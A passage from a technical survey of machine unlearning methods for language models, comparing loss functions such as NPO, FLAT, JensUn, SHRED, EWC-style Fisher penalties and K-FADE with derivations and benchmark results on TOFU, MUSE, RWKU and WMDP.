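The choice of optimiser can weaken even the slowing effect. Zhang and colleagues train with AdamW, which they note is insensitive to the overall scale of the loss because it divides each update by a running estimate of the gradient's size. If the weights of all the forget examples shrink together, the actual steps may shrink much less than the formula implies.

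On TOFU, a Llama 2 model trained with gradient ascent answered a question about the first president of the United States by repeating the fragment "narr", while a model trained with NPO and a retain loss named George Washington in a fluent sentence. But much of the benefit came from the retain loss. When Zhang and colleagues raised its weight from 0 to 5 while removing a tenth of the authors, utility improved with every increase. Up to a weight of 2, the model's answers about the forgotten authors also became more like a retrained model's. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the retain loss preserved the form of a normal answer while NPO removed the facts.

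### Template answers in FLAT

Lowering the probability of one answer leaves open what the model should produce instead. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning via Loss Adjustment with Only Forget Data*, specify a replacement. Their method, FLAT, pairs each forget prompt x with a template answer y_e, such as "I don't know", alongside the answer to be forgotten, y_f. It then maximises an f-divergence between the two kinds of answer. The f-divergences are a family of measures of how much two distributions differ, and KL is one of them. The loss is

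$$L_{\text{FLAT}} = -g^*\big(P(x, y_e)\big) + f^*\big(g^*(P(x, y_f))\big)$$

P is the average probability that the model gives to the words of an answer, and the choice of divergence fixes the functions g* and f*. For total variation, another member of the family, g*(v) is ½ tanh v and f*(u) is u, so the loss is

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\tanh P(x, y_e) + \tfrac{1}{2}\tanh P(x, y_f)$$

An average probability lies between 0 and 1, so this loss stays between −0.38 and 0.38. For KL, the loss is −P(x, y_e) + exp(P(x, y_f) − 1). Its weight on forgetting falls from 1 to 0.37 as the old answer's probability drops from 1 to 0, while its weight on learning the template stays at 1.

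Most of the protection comes from leaving out the logarithm. For a word with probability p, the derivative of p with respect to the word's raw score is p(1 − p), which, unlike the derivative of log p, approaches zero as the word becomes improbable. The table compares the total size of each loss's gradient on the model's raw scores, for a one-word answer to which the original model gave a probability of 0.99.

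| Current probability of the answer | Gradient ascent | NPO, β = 1 | FLAT, total variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.004 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.20 |
| 0.1 | 1.80 | 0.33 | 0.09 |
| 0.001 | 2.00 | 0.004 | 0.001 |

The learning rate can rescale a whole column, so what matters is how the values change down each column. Gradient ascent's updates keep growing, while those of the other two shrink once the answer has become unlikely. All three start with small updates on a firmly memorised word.

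A model that learns refusals from the template may start refusing other questions too. When Zhang and colleagues used DPO with "I don't know" as the preferred answer, the model declined to name the first president, even with a retain loss. Wang and colleagues tested FLAT on TOFU with two kinds of template, refusals and ordinary but unrelated answers. With total variation and Llama 2 7B, refusals brought the model closer to a retrained one on the forgotten authors. Ordinary answers better preserved what it wrote about the remaining authors, scoring 0.96 on text overlap, compared with 0.88 for refusals and 0.98 for the original model.

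### The Jensen–Shannon loss in JensUn

Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning That Lasts*, also train the model to refuse, but they measure its distance from the refusal with the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD):

$$\mathrm{JSD}(P \,\|\, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, M) + \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, M), \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P + Q)$$

JensUn uses the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) as its forget loss. The JSD can never exceed log 2, about 0.69, whereas the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence has no upper limit. JensUn creates a target refusal by repeating the words "No idea" to the length of the original answer. At each position, the loss is the JSD between the model's predictions and a distribution that puts all its probability on the next word of the refusal.

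Gradient ascent does most of its harm late in a run, but training towards a fixed refusal can do harm at the very beginning, when the model finds the refusal improbable. Let q be the probability of the required word. Singh and colleagues show that the total gradient on the raw scores is 2(1 − q) for KL and

$$q(1-q)\log\frac{1+q}{q}$$

for JSD. At q = 0.001 these are 2.0 and 0.007, so KL starts with a violent push and JSD with a very gentle one. At q = 0.5 they are 1.0 and 0.27.

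Small forget gradients matter early in training because a penalty on drift has no gradient until the model has drifted, so it cannot counteract a large forget gradient at the start. JensUn's retain loss, the JSD between the current and original models' outputs on a retain set, is a penalty of this kind. All the reported results use it. They are evidence about the shape of the forgetting loss, but little evidence of how JensUn would perform with the forget set alone.

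Singh and colleagues tested JensUn on 100 questions about five lesser-known historical topics, including the Cod Wars and the Salem witch trials. They counted an answer as remembered if the model gave it in response to any rewording of the question. JensUn cut the share of answers remembered from 76% to zero, and a version with KL losses cut it to 1%. Accuracy on related questions fell from 60.1% to 56.0% with JensUn and to 51.3% with KL. An AI judge also compared each model's answers to general requests with the original model's. On a scale where 0.5 means equal quality, JensUn scored 0.48 and the KL version scored 0.36.

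Removing knowledge of ten famous people in the RWKU benchmark was harder. JensUn lowered worst-case accuracy on fill-in-the-blank questions about them from 91.0% to 16.3%. But average accuracy on neighbouring facts also fell substantially, from 59.6% to 40.8%, even though JensUn used both a bounded loss and a retain set.

### Bounded losses on their own

Without a retain set, outcomes range from almost no forgetting to complete collapse. On the news half of MUSE, Wang and colleagues found that gradient ascent and NPO both reduced the retained-knowledge score from 55.2 to zero. *Not Every Token Needs Forgetting* (Wan, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2025) reports the same zeros. With FLAT, the score was 38.5 using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, 31.8 using total variation, 0.2 using the Pearson divergence, and zero using KL.

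KL had been among the best variants in Wang and colleagues' experiment on a Harry Potter book, so success on one forget set did not reliably predict success on another. Weak forgetting also explains part of that earlier success. They measured forgetting as the gap between how closely the model's continuations match the book and how closely those of a model not fine-tuned on it do. FLAT with KL lowered average accuracy on nine general tests only slightly, from 47.6% to 46.9%, but it also reduced the gap only from 1.53 to 1.32.

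*CALIBURN* (Yang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) compares several of these losses on WMDP's biology questions, using Zephyr-7B. Random guessing scores 25% on both tests in the table.

| Method | Retain set | WMDP biology | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | 63.7 | 58.1 |
| Gradient ascent | No | 24.7 | 25.3 |
| NPO | No | 62.7 | 56.9 |
| SimNPO | No | 27.1 | 47.4 |
| FLAT | No | 25.6 | 27.2 |
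| CALIBURN | No | 28.4 | 51.4 |
| RMU | No | 25.8 | 25.5 |
| RMU | Yes | 31.9 | 57.2 |

NPO left the biology score almost unchanged. FLAT, like gradient ascent, removed the biology knowledge along with nearly everything else that MMLU measures. The results for SimNPO, a variant of NPO that drops the original model from the formula and corrects for answer length, fell between the two.

CALIBURN is Yang and colleagues' own method. It weights the gradient of each word separately, by

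$$\beta\, \frac{p^{\beta}}{p^{\beta} + (1-p)^{\beta}}$$

where p is the word's current probability. A word that the model still predicts confidently gets a strong push, and one that it has already forgotten gets almost none. This gave the best balance of the forget-only methods in the table, though it still cost 6.7 points of MMLU, compared with 0.9 for RMU with a retain set.

Yang and colleagues tried several settings for each method and reported the best. Another team might have found better settings for FLAT, but someone with only a forget set would struggle to do so, because choosing good settings requires a way to measure what the model has lost.

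### Distance in the weights

The simplest anchor adds a penalty on the squared distance from the original weights θ₀:

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{forget}}(\theta) + \frac{\mu}{2}\,\|\theta - \theta_0\|^2$$

Ordinary weight decay looks similar but pulls the weights towards zero, so it gives the original model no special status.

Close to the original weights θ₀, changing the weights by d increases forgetting by g·d, where g is the forget gradient, and the anchor adds a penalty of μ‖d‖²/2. Forgetting minus the penalty is largest at d = g/μ, which differs from a plain gradient step only in length. So, to a first approximation, anchoring does the same damage as stopping gradient ascent early at the same amount of forgetting.

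Penalizing the squared distance from the original weights stops the forgetting loss from pushing the weights away indefinitely. In a linear classifier, the log-probability of the forget data falls roughly in proportion to the distance moved, while the penalty grows with the square of that distance, so the penalty eventually outweighs the benefit of moving further. The penalty also keeps the weights at their original values in directions that the forget inputs don't use, because the forgetting loss doesn't push them that way. Abilities that share directions with the forget text can still be damaged. A penalty that counts some weights more than others could protect them, but it requires an estimate of which weights matter.

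### Low-rank updates

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes each original weight matrix W₀ and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to it, giving W = W₀ + BA. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 16, LoRA trains 131,072 numbers instead of 16.8 million. People mostly choose it to save memory. Training fewer numbers does not by itself mean that LoRA preserves more of the model.

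LoRA limits how many directions an update can combine but not how far it can go in each, and a large change in a single direction can ruin a model. In the quadratic account of damage, restricting the available directions can never lower the minimum damage for a given amount of forgetting, and can easily raise it, because the least damaging update may need directions that the restriction excludes.

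Hu and colleagues tested SHRED, their forget-only method, on TOFU with both rank-16 adapters and full fine-tuning. The adapters forgot at the same pace, but their utility settled about 8 points lower. Hu and colleagues suspect that removing some predictions while preserving the rest requires a full-rank update. They used the same learning rate for both, however, and the adapters might do better if tuned separately. By contrast, an optimiser with 8-bit internal states halved memory use and matched the full-precision optimiser throughout.

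### Anchoring the outputs on forget text

An anchor can also constrain the model's predictions by penalising the KL divergence between its current and original outputs. When computed on forget text, this penalty directly opposes the change the forget loss is meant to produce.

Researchers have even disagreed about whether to reward or penalize KL divergence on the forget set. Zhang and colleagues describe an earlier method that rewards a large divergence. In their runs, the divergence exploded under gradient ascent but grew slowly and levelled off under NPO. They conclude that a moderate, stable value is preferable, since the model should still write normal sentences with different content.

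One way to avoid the conflict is to anchor only the words that carry none of the unwanted information. *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* (Zhou, Zytko and colleagues, 2025) divides each forget answer into unwanted words and general words, using either ChatGPT or DistilBERT. DistilBERT guesses each word from its surroundings, and the words it guesses correctly count as general.

Their experiments on TOFU separate the effect of leaving general words out of the forget loss from the effect of training on them. Plain NPO reduced utility by 86%, from 0.76 to 0.11. Applying NPO only to the unwanted words still reduced it by 74%, and the model became worse at predicting the general words even though no loss was pushing it away from them. Adding ordinary training on the general words kept their loss low and made utility fall much more slowly. Leaving the general words out of the forget loss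 therefore protected them very little, and most of the benefit came from training on them.

The same team traced part of the remaining decline to how NPO lowers a word's probability. A model can make a word less likely by reducing that word's raw score or by raising the scores of many others, but raising the other scores distorts its predictions more widely. Replacing NPO with a loss on the unwanted words' raw scores preserved most of the model's utility while achieving comparable forgetting.

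Wan and colleagues choose which words to unlearn differently, by comparing the predictions of two helper models. One is typically trained on all the data and the other on the retain set alone, and the method selects the words on which their predictions differ. This gives a principled definition of forget-specific information, but it requires retain data.

### How SHRED works

SHRED takes word selection furthest within the limits of forget-only unlearning, because the original model itself supplies both the selection and the anchor. Hu and colleagues describe four stages:

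1. The original model, which serves as a fixed teacher, reads each forget text and gives a probability distribution for every next word. SHRED skips the opening words, or the question in a question-and-answer pair. A low probability there may only mean that the model has had too little context.
2. SHRED ranks the remaining positions by the probability that the teacher gave to the actual word. The lowest 50%, by default, become forget positions. These tend to hold the words that carry specific information.
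3. It builds a target distribution for each position. At a forget position it removes the memorised word and rescales the teacher's leading alternatives to add up to one. At every other position it keeps the teacher's distribution over its leading words.
4. A copy of the model trains to match these targets, by minimising the sum of the KL divergences over all positions.

If the teacher gives "1951" a probability of 0.90 as an author's year of birth, "1971" 0.04, and two other years 0.03 each, the target gives "1951" zero and the others 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30. When the removal must also hold for paraphrased questions, a second variant removes all the most likely words that together hold 90% of the probability.

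SHRED's loss has a definite target, so its gradient shrinks as the model approaches it. At a forget position, the loss begins at −log(1 − p), where p is the probability of the memorised word, and the total gradient on the raw scores is 2p, compared with 2(1 − p) for gradient ascent. SHRED's gradient is therefore largest while the model still remembers the word and close to zero afterwards. This calculation assumes that the memorised word is among the words over which the student is scored. Hu and colleagues' written definition excludes it, but then the student would match the target before training began, so their implementation presumably includes it.

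UNDIAL, an earlier method by Dong and colleagues, uses the same kind of self-distillation but lowers the memorised word's score at every position in the forget text. In "The author was born in Karachi", it would lower the scores of "was" and "in" as well as "Karachi". This directly damages ordinary language and leaves no positions to serve as an anchor.

Selecting words by probability can also miss some that should be removed. Once a model has produced the first part of a name or date, the rest may be easy to predict and so not be selected. When asked for the birth date of an invented author born on June 9, 1951, the model unlearned with SHRED answered March 25, 1951, which still has the correct year. Wan and colleagues guard against this by also unlearning the two words on either side of each one they select.

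### What SHRED preserves

Hu and colleagues varied the share of forget positions from 10% to 100% on TOFU. At 10%, the model kept most of its utility but forgot little. At 100%, which is essentially UNDIAL's approach, it forgot the most but also lost the most utility, and the best trade-offs between the two were worse than at smaller shares. Shares of 50% to 75% gave the best results.

This comparison changes two things at once, because a smaller share both spares ordinary words from removal and provides more anchor positions. Zhou, Zytko and colleagues' results suggest that the anchor matters more, at least with NPO as the forgetting loss.

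Smaller batches also preserved utility better, down to a single example per step. Hu and colleagues suggest that averaging over many forget examples cancels what is specific to each one and leaves what they have in common, which is more likely to matter for other abilities too. This explanation fits the account of damage through overlap, but they did not test it separately. Utility at the better settings also stayed within 0.02 for tens of thousands of steps after training converged. This stability is useful without a retain set because nobody has to guess when to stop.

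SHRED's forgetting was fairly deep by one test. When Hu and colleagues retrained several unlearned models on 40 of the 400 forgotten TOFU examples, the average probability of the correct answers on the forget set rose by 0.15 for SHRED, compared with 0.47 for NPO, 0.67 for RMU, and 0.05 for a model that had never seen the forget set.

On TOFU, the utility score ended slightly above the original model's, despite a considerable loss of knowledge about the invented authors in the retain set. The probability of correct answers about those authors fell from 0.99 to 0.74, while it rose from 0.07 to 0.25 for questions about real authors and from 0.02 to 0.11 for world facts. The gains outweighed the loss because TOFU combines these scores with a harmonic mean, which is most sensitive to very low scores. Hu and colleagues think that fine-tuning on TOFU had suppressed real-world knowledge and that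 SHRED partly undid this.

The losses are clearer on other benchmarks. On MUSE's news articles, SHRED reduced verbatim recall of the forget set from 0.584 to 0.202, close to the retrained model's 0.208. But retained knowledge fell from 0.552 to 0.389, while retraining kept it at 0.550. On MUSE's books, retained knowledge fell from 0.669 to 0.519.

RWKU is the most demanding of these tests for general ability because its targets are real people the model learned about in pre-training. Its utility score combines general knowledge, reasoning, truthfulness, factual recall and fluency.

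| Method | Retain set | Memory of the targets | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | 80.1 | 63.5 |
| Gradient ascent | No | 8.1 | 24.5 |
| SHRED | No | 27.7 | 56.5 |
| Cross-entropy unlearning | Yes | 26.5 | 58.2 |
| RMU | Yes | 35.0 | 46.5 |
| NPO | Yes | 50.6 | 60.5 |

SHRED lost 7 points of utility, while gradient ascent lost 39. SHRED also beat RMU on both measures, although RMU had a retain set. Cross-entropy unlearning, which trains on retain data, did slightly better than SHRED on both. Careful use of the forget set can therefore make up for much of the missing retain data, but these results don't support Hu and colleagues' broader claim that SHRED outperforms methods with a retain set.

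### Whole domains and unrelated abilities

SHRED can remove only what the forget text contains. That is usually enough for a birth date or a news article, but no collection of documents covers everything a model might know about a field such as cybersecurity. On WMDP's cybersecurity questions, SHRED lowered accuracy by only about 3 to 5 points, and more aggressive settings made MMLU scores collapse.

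Hu and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between WMDP's forget documents and its questions. A keyword from the correct answer appeared somewhere in the documents for 92.9% of the biology questions but only 46.1% of the cybersecurity ones. They read five of the cybersecurity matches and judged that only one reflected shared knowledge. In another, the match was the word "address", which referred to memory in the question and to network hardware in the document. They estimate that the documents contain the knowledge needed to answer only 10–15% of the questions, though five examples are very few to base an estimate on.

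Other methods lowered accuracy much more using WMDP's cybersecurity documents. In Yang and colleagues' tests on the same model, CALIBURN lowered accuracy from 44.0% to 28.7%, while MMLU fell from 58.1% to 53.0%. RMU with a retain set reached 26.9% and kept MMLU at 57.8%. So the documents are enough to suppress the domain, even if they don't contain the answers. Hu and colleagues argue that RMU does this by disrupting reasoning about the domain in general. This disruption would count as collateral damage under the retraining goal, but it is the intended result under the suppression goal, where SHRED's precision is a disadvantage.

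The same dependence on the forget text limits what SHRED can protect. Its anchor consists of the ordinary words in the forget documents, so it penalizes updates that disturb grammar, common phrases or the documents' style. But the anchor has no gradient until the model's predictions at those words change, so the loss doesn't penalize an update that damages arithmetic or programming while leaving those predictions unchanged.

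How much this matters depends on how far unrelated abilities share weights with ordinary language. On Hubble, a set of models that researchers pre-trained with known documents inserted, SHRED left MMLU at or slightly above its original level of 50.1%. But Hubble's targets are inserted texts, which a model may lose without much effect on anything else. The fall on RWKU, where the targets are well-known people, suggests that ordinary words are an incomplete substitute for retain data when the knowledge is more entangled.

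Refusals of harmful requests are especially vulnerable. A biography or a news article contains no such request, so neither the forget positions nor the anchor positions would normally trigger a refusal. The output anchor loss on that text could stay close to zero even if the model stopped refusing.

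## Weighting the penalty by Fisher information

The simplest anchor penalises changes to all weights equally. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), a continual learning method that Kirkpatrick and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2017, instead penalises changes to each weight in proportion to its Fisher information. The Fisher information should come from the data to be kept, which is unavailable in forget-only unlearning.

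### Deriving the penalty

EWC follows from Bayes' rule. Suppose a model trains on old data and then on new data. The probability of a set of weights θ, given both, satisfies

$$\log p(\theta \mid D_{\text{old}}, D_{\text{new}}) = \log p(D_{\text{new}} \mid \theta) + \log p(\theta \mid D_{\text{old}}) + \text{constant}$$

The first term on the right is the negative of the ordinary training loss on the new data. The second term contains everything that the old data implies about the weights, so anyone who knew it exactly could discard the old data. It is too complicated to store, so EWC approximates it.

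The Laplace approximation replaces this distribution with a Gaussian centred on the trained weights θ₀. Training has brought the log-probability to a peak, where its slope is zero, so the first term that varies is quadratic:

$$\log p(\theta \mid D_{\text{old}}) \approx \text{constant} - \tfrac{1}{2}(\theta - \theta_0)^\top H\, (\theta - \theta_0)$$

H is the curvature at the peak. For a well-fitted model it is roughly the Fisher matrix G times the number of old examples. EWC keeps only the diagonal of G, which gives one number per weight, and reverses the signs to obtain a loss:

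$$L_{\text{EWC}}(\theta) = L_{\text{new}}(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2} \sum_i G_{ii}\, (\theta_i - \theta_{0,i})^2$$

The constant λ absorbs the number of examples, and researchers tune it in practice. In unlearning, the forget loss replaces L_new. The penalty is the quadratic estimate of damage, ½d′Gd, without the terms that involve two different weights. If all the G_ii were equal, the penalty would be the plain anchor.

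As van de Ven (2025), in *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning*, sets out, the diagonal entries are

$$G_{ii} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_{\text{old}}}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_{\theta_0}(\cdot \mid x)} \left[\left(\frac{\partial \log p_\theta(y \mid x)}{\partial \theta_i}\right)^{2}\right]$$

with the derivative taken at the original weights. As before, the answers y come from the model's own predictions.

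### True and empirical Fisher

Many implementations compute the empirical Fisher, which uses the correct answer from the dataset instead of an answer drawn from the model and can differ greatly from the true Fisher. For example, if the model answers a yes-or-no question correctly with probability p, the derivative of the log-probability with respect to the model's raw score is 1 − p for the correct answer and −p for the wrong one. The true Fisher averages the squares of both, weighted by their probabilities, which gives p(1 − p). The empirical Fisher uses only the correct answer's square, (1 − p)².

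| Probability of the correct answer | True Fisher | Empirical Fisher |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.0099 | 0.0001 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.81 |

The empirical Fisher is a poor guide to which abilities need protection because it gives almost no weight to examples the model predicts well and the most weight to those it gets wrong.

Van de Ven compared several ways of computing the Fisher information on a network that learned to classify five pairs of image categories in turn. Final accuracy was 69.5% without EWC, 84.9% with the exact Fisher and 83.3% with the empirical one. Van de Ven recommends the exact version, but the 1.6-point gap is only about 1.6 times its standard error, and using EWC at all mattered much more than the choice of estimate. Computing the exact Fisher on just 500 old examples gave 84.6%, so a small sample of the right data can evidently be enough.

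Some popular software libraries sum the gradients of a whole batch before squaring them, which lets opposing gradients cancel. This version reached 83.4%, but in a simpler test on handwritten digits, it needed a λ orders of magnitude larger than the exact version did. Someone doing forget-only unlearning therefore can't safely copy λ from another paper.

### Using the forget set

The forget set is always available, and some researchers have computed the Fisher information on it. Panda, Sourav and Prathosh (2024), in *Partially Blinded Unlearning*, derive such a method for image classifiers. With D for all the training data, F for the forget set and R for the rest, Bayes' rule gives

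$$\log p(\theta \mid R) = \log p(\theta \mid D) - \log p(F \mid \theta) + \text{constant}$$

Maximising this lowers the probability of the forget set while keeping the weights plausible given all the original data. The Laplace approximation turns the second requirement into a penalty that uses the Fisher matrix on D. For independent examples, this matrix is the sum of the matrices on R and F. Panda and colleagues have only F, so they drop the part from R and add a plain anchor. With d for the change in the weights, their loss is

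$$\alpha \log p(F \mid \theta) + \beta\, d^\top I(F)\, d + \gamma\, \|d\|^2$$

where I(F) is the Fisher matrix on the forget set. The part they drop is the part that protects the retained data. Panda and colleagues acknowledge that their substitution maximises an upper bound on the true objective, when a lower bound would be preferable. A high upper bound doesn't guarantee that the objective itself is high.

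The Fisher term also partly counteracts the forgetting objective. Close to the original weights, log p(F | θ) curves downwards by about ½d′I(F)d. If β is half of α, the Fisher term cancels this curvature, leaving gradient ascent with a plain anchor. If β is larger, the term resists movement in the directions that affect the forget set most, where forgetting is easiest.

Ren, Rammohan and colleagues use the forget set in a similar way in *Retain-Free Machine Unlearning for Speech Emotion Recognition* (2025). They trained models to recognise seven emotions in Italian speech, then removed between 10 and 100 recordings using either gradient ascent or training on random wrong labels. To protect the remaining knowledge, they added two terms to the loss. One trains the model on adversarial examples, which are forget recordings altered slightly to push the model towards a different emotion. The other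 is an EWC penalty based on the empirical Fisher, calculated from gradients of the ordinary training loss on the forget set.

Their description of the weighting is contradictory. They write that weights with higher estimated importance are constrained more strongly, but they also say they use an "inverse square-root weighting", which would constrain those weights less. The two versions behave very differently. Suppose a model has two weights and a forget gradient of (3, 1), so that the Fisher values from a single forget example are 9 and 1. The table shows the damage from one unit of forgetting when the retained abilities depend mainly on the first weight, G = diag(100, 1), or mainly on the second, G = diag(1, 100).

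| Penalty | Change in the weights | Damage, first weight matters | Damage, second weight matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for both weights | (0.30, 0.10) | 4.5 | 0.55 |
| Proportional to the forget-set Fisher | (0.17, 0.50) | 1.5 | 12.5 |
| Inverse square root of the forget-set Fisher | (0.32, 0.04) | 5.2 | 0.12 |
| Proportional to the retained-data Fisher | depends on G | 0.46 | 0.06 |

The proportional penalty protects the weight that should change. The first weight has three times as much influence on forgetting as the second, but under this penalty the second moves three times as far. The inverse version concentrates the change on the first weight, which is sensible if little else depends on it. If much else does, the proportional version works better. Each version does well in only one of these cases because neither contains any information about the retained abilities.

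In the experiments, adding the EWC penalty usually helped. Using gradient ascent to remove 30 recordings lowered average recall on the remaining training data from 0.995 to 0.218. Adversarial examples raised it to 0.851, and adding EWC raised it to 0.948, while recall on the forget set stayed near chance. With 100 recordings removed, recall on the remaining data was 0.210 with gradient ascent alone, 0.399 with adversarial examples, and 0.586 with EWC added. When random labels replaced gradient ascent, EWC raised recall at 100 recordings only from 0.775 to 0.791.

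But Ren, Rammohan and colleagues also changed the limit on the adversarial perturbations, from 0.7 without EWC to 0.1 with it, so smaller perturbations may explain some of the gain. They did not test a plain anchor either, so their results suggest that restraining the weights is useful, but not that the forget set identifies which weights to restrain.

### Samples from the model

A language model can generate both inputs and answers, so anyone with the weights can sample text and compute the true Fisher on it. Selective Amnesia, an unlearning method for image generators, does something similar with generated images. The samples may contain few examples of rare abilities, and they can include the target knowledge unless somebody filters it out.

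Classifiers are harder to sample from because they don't generate inputs. In *A Certified Unlearning Approach without Access to Source Data*, Basaran, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) treat inputs that receive high raw scores as probable and search for them with noisy gradient steps. They use these samples only to estimate how far their substitute data is from the original data, and they compute the curvature from the substitute data.

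### Public or substitute data

To estimate the curvature of the retained data, Basaran and colleagues use the formula

$$\hat{H}_R = \frac{n H_S - m H_F}{n - m}$$

where n is the number of training examples, m the number to forget, H_S the average curvature on the substitute data and H_F the average curvature on the forget set. Subtracting H_F makes sense if the substitute data resembles the whole training set, including the part to be forgotten. They then take one Newton step, which multiplies the forget gradient by the inverse of this matrix, and add random noise to the weights.

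The noise makes the result statistically hard to distinguish from a retrained model. The noise must be larger when the substitute data differs more from the original. The formal guarantee assumes that this difference is known, but without the original data it can only be estimated, so the guarantee is weaker in practice.

With linear classifiers on images of dog breeds, the substitute data worked almost as well as the real data. When the two differed most, accuracy on the retained images was 85.2% with substitute curvature, 85.3% with true curvature and 87.3% after retraining. But the substitute images came from the same dataset and differed mainly in the proportions of each breed. WikiText differs far more from the full range of text a language model was trained on.

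### Statistics stored during training

In *Hessian-Free Online Certified Unlearning*, Qiao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) store a vector for each training example that approximates how the weights would differ if the model had trained without that example. They can then remove an example using only vector addition, which takes milliseconds.

This would be impractical for a large language model. Each vector has one entry per weight, so a model with seven billion weights and a million training documents would require 7 × 10¹⁵ numbers. A diagonal Fisher needs only one number per weight for the whole training set. A publisher could release it as a single file, about the size of the model, that others could use for any later removal.

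### Estimating the missing curvature

Ahmed and colleagues try to recover the curvature of the retained data from the trained model and the forget set alone. At the minimum of the total training loss, the gradients on the two sets cancel, so the forget gradient reveals the retain gradient. If the weights then shift by a small random amount d, the retain loss changes by

$$\Delta L_R(d) \approx -\nabla L_F \cdot d + \tfrac{1}{2}\, d^\top H_R\, d$$

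One could solve for H_R by measuring the left-hand side for many shifts. That is impossible without the retain data, so Ahmed and colleagues use the change in the forget loss instead. They argue that the two changes must be close because both are small when d is small. But the curvature term is even smaller because it shrinks with the square of d.

Expanding the forget loss in the same way shows what the method actually estimates. With ΔL_F in place of ΔL_R, a candidate matrix H leaves the error

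$$\tfrac{1}{2}\, d^\top (H - H_F)\, d - 2\, \nabla L_F \cdot d$$

The shifts d and −d are equally likely, so no choice of H can reduce the second part on average. The best fit is therefore H = H_F. To second order, and given enough random shifts, the method recovers the curvature of the forget set.

This is a good substitute when the forget set is a random sample of the training data, as it was in their experiments. When they removed a random 10% of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, a linear classifier scored 70% on test images with their method, 72% with retraining and 52% with gradient ascent. When they removed 15%, their method scored 59% and retraining 73%. For the 10% removal, accuracy rose from 57% with 250 shifts to 72% with 1,000.

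This estimate has the same weakness as the forget-set Fisher when the target is a subject like biological weapons, because a forget set on that subject isn't a random sample of what a language model knows. The estimate also requires a matrix with an entry for every pair of weights, which is far too large for a language model unless a simpler structure replaces it.

### What a diagonal penalty misses

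EWC looks at each weight separately, but the effects of two weights can cancel. Suppose that

$$G = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.9 \\ 0.9 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad g = (1, 0)$$

so that only the first weight affects forgetting. A diagonal penalty uses only the two ones on the diagonal of G and finds no reason to change the second weight. One unit of forgetting then requires the step (1, 0), which does 0.5 units of damage.

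Under the full matrix, the least damaging step is (1, −0.9). The retained outputs depend mostly on the sum of the two weights, so lowering the second nearly cancels the effect of raising the first. The damage is ½(1 − 1.62 + 0.81), or 0.095, less than a fifth as much. Under the diagonal penalty, this step would appear worse, with an estimated damage of 0.905.

The full matrix for a language model is too large to store. A single layer with a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix has 16.8 million weights, so its part of G has about 2.8 × 10¹⁴ entries. Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (K-FAC) keeps many of the interactions within a layer and needs much less memory.

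Suppose a layer multiplies its input a by a weight matrix W to produce s = Wa. Let δ be the derivative of the log-probability with respect to s. The gradient for W consists of every product of an entry of a with an entry of δ, so this layer's part of the Fisher matrix is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[aa^\top \otimes \delta\delta^\top\right] \approx \mathbb{E}\left[aa^\top\right] \otimes \mathbb{E}\left[\delta\delta^\top\right] = A \otimes S$$

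The symbol ⊗ denotes the Kronecker product, which multiplies every entry of one matrix by every entry of the other. The approximation assumes that a and δ vary independently, and K-FAC also ignores interactions between layers. For the layer above, A and S have 33.6 million entries in total. Inverting A and S separately gives the inverse of their Kronecker product, so the corrected update for W is S⁻¹ΓA⁻¹, where Γ is the forget gradient arranged as a matrix.

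A refinement, eigenvalue-corrected K-FAC (EK-FAC), keeps the directions given by A and S but measures the sensitivity along each one in another pass over the data. It stores one extra number per weight.

### K-FADE

McKinney and colleagues build their Gauss–Newton method, K-FADE, on these approximations. The algorithm divides the forget set into K parts and takes one step for each:

1. Run the current model on the retain data and compute the factors A and S for each chosen layer.
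2. Add damping and invert the factors.
3. Compute the average forget gradient g on the current part of the forget set.
4. Multiply g by the approximate inverse of G to get the direction r.
5. Change the weights by αr/√(g·r), where α is the step size.

The division in the last step gives every update the same predicted effect on the retained outputs. Ignoring damping, d′Gd equals α², so the predicted KL divergence is α²/2 however large the forget gradient is. K-FADE solves directly for the balance between forgetting and retention at each step, whereas ordinary EWC adds its penalty to the loss and approaches that balance over many optimiser steps.

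For WMDP, McKinney and colleagues increase the log-odds against each word in the forget text. The derivative of this quantity with respect to the word's raw score always has size one, so it doesn't shrink for firmly memorised words as it does under gradient ascent. It also doesn't shrink after the model has forgotten the word, but the fixed number and size of the steps limit the damage.

K-FADE needs retain data or a proxy for it. To remove WMDP's biology knowledge from Zephyr-7B, McKinney and colleagues took four steps and fitted G using only public encyclopedia text, 4,000 sequences from WikiText (about two million tokens). They took another four steps for cybersecurity, fitting G on 4,000 WikiText sequences and 4,000 more from WMDP's cybersecurity retain set, which is harmless text close to the target that somebody had to collect.

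The updates changed only the feed-forward weights in layers 3 to 6. Biology accuracy fell from 64.3% to 30.1% and cybersecurity accuracy from 44.7% to 27.7%, while MMLU accuracy fell from 58.4% to 57.2%. RMU performed about equally well on all three measures, so K-FADE's advantage on this benchmark was that it changed other outputs less, as mentioned earlier.

On TOFU, McKinney and colleagues fitted G on the real retain set and took a single step. TOFU's forget quality is the p-value of a test that compares how strongly the unlearned and retrained models prefer true answers to similar false ones. A value near one means that the test finds no difference. These are the results for Llama 2 7B after removing a tenth of the authors:

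| Method | Forget quality | Utility | Text overlap on retained authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.98 |
| Gradient Difference | 0.0003 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| SimNPO | 0.02 | 0.52 | 0.44 |
| SOUL | below 0.0001 | 0.58 | 0.45 |
| K-FADE | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.52 |

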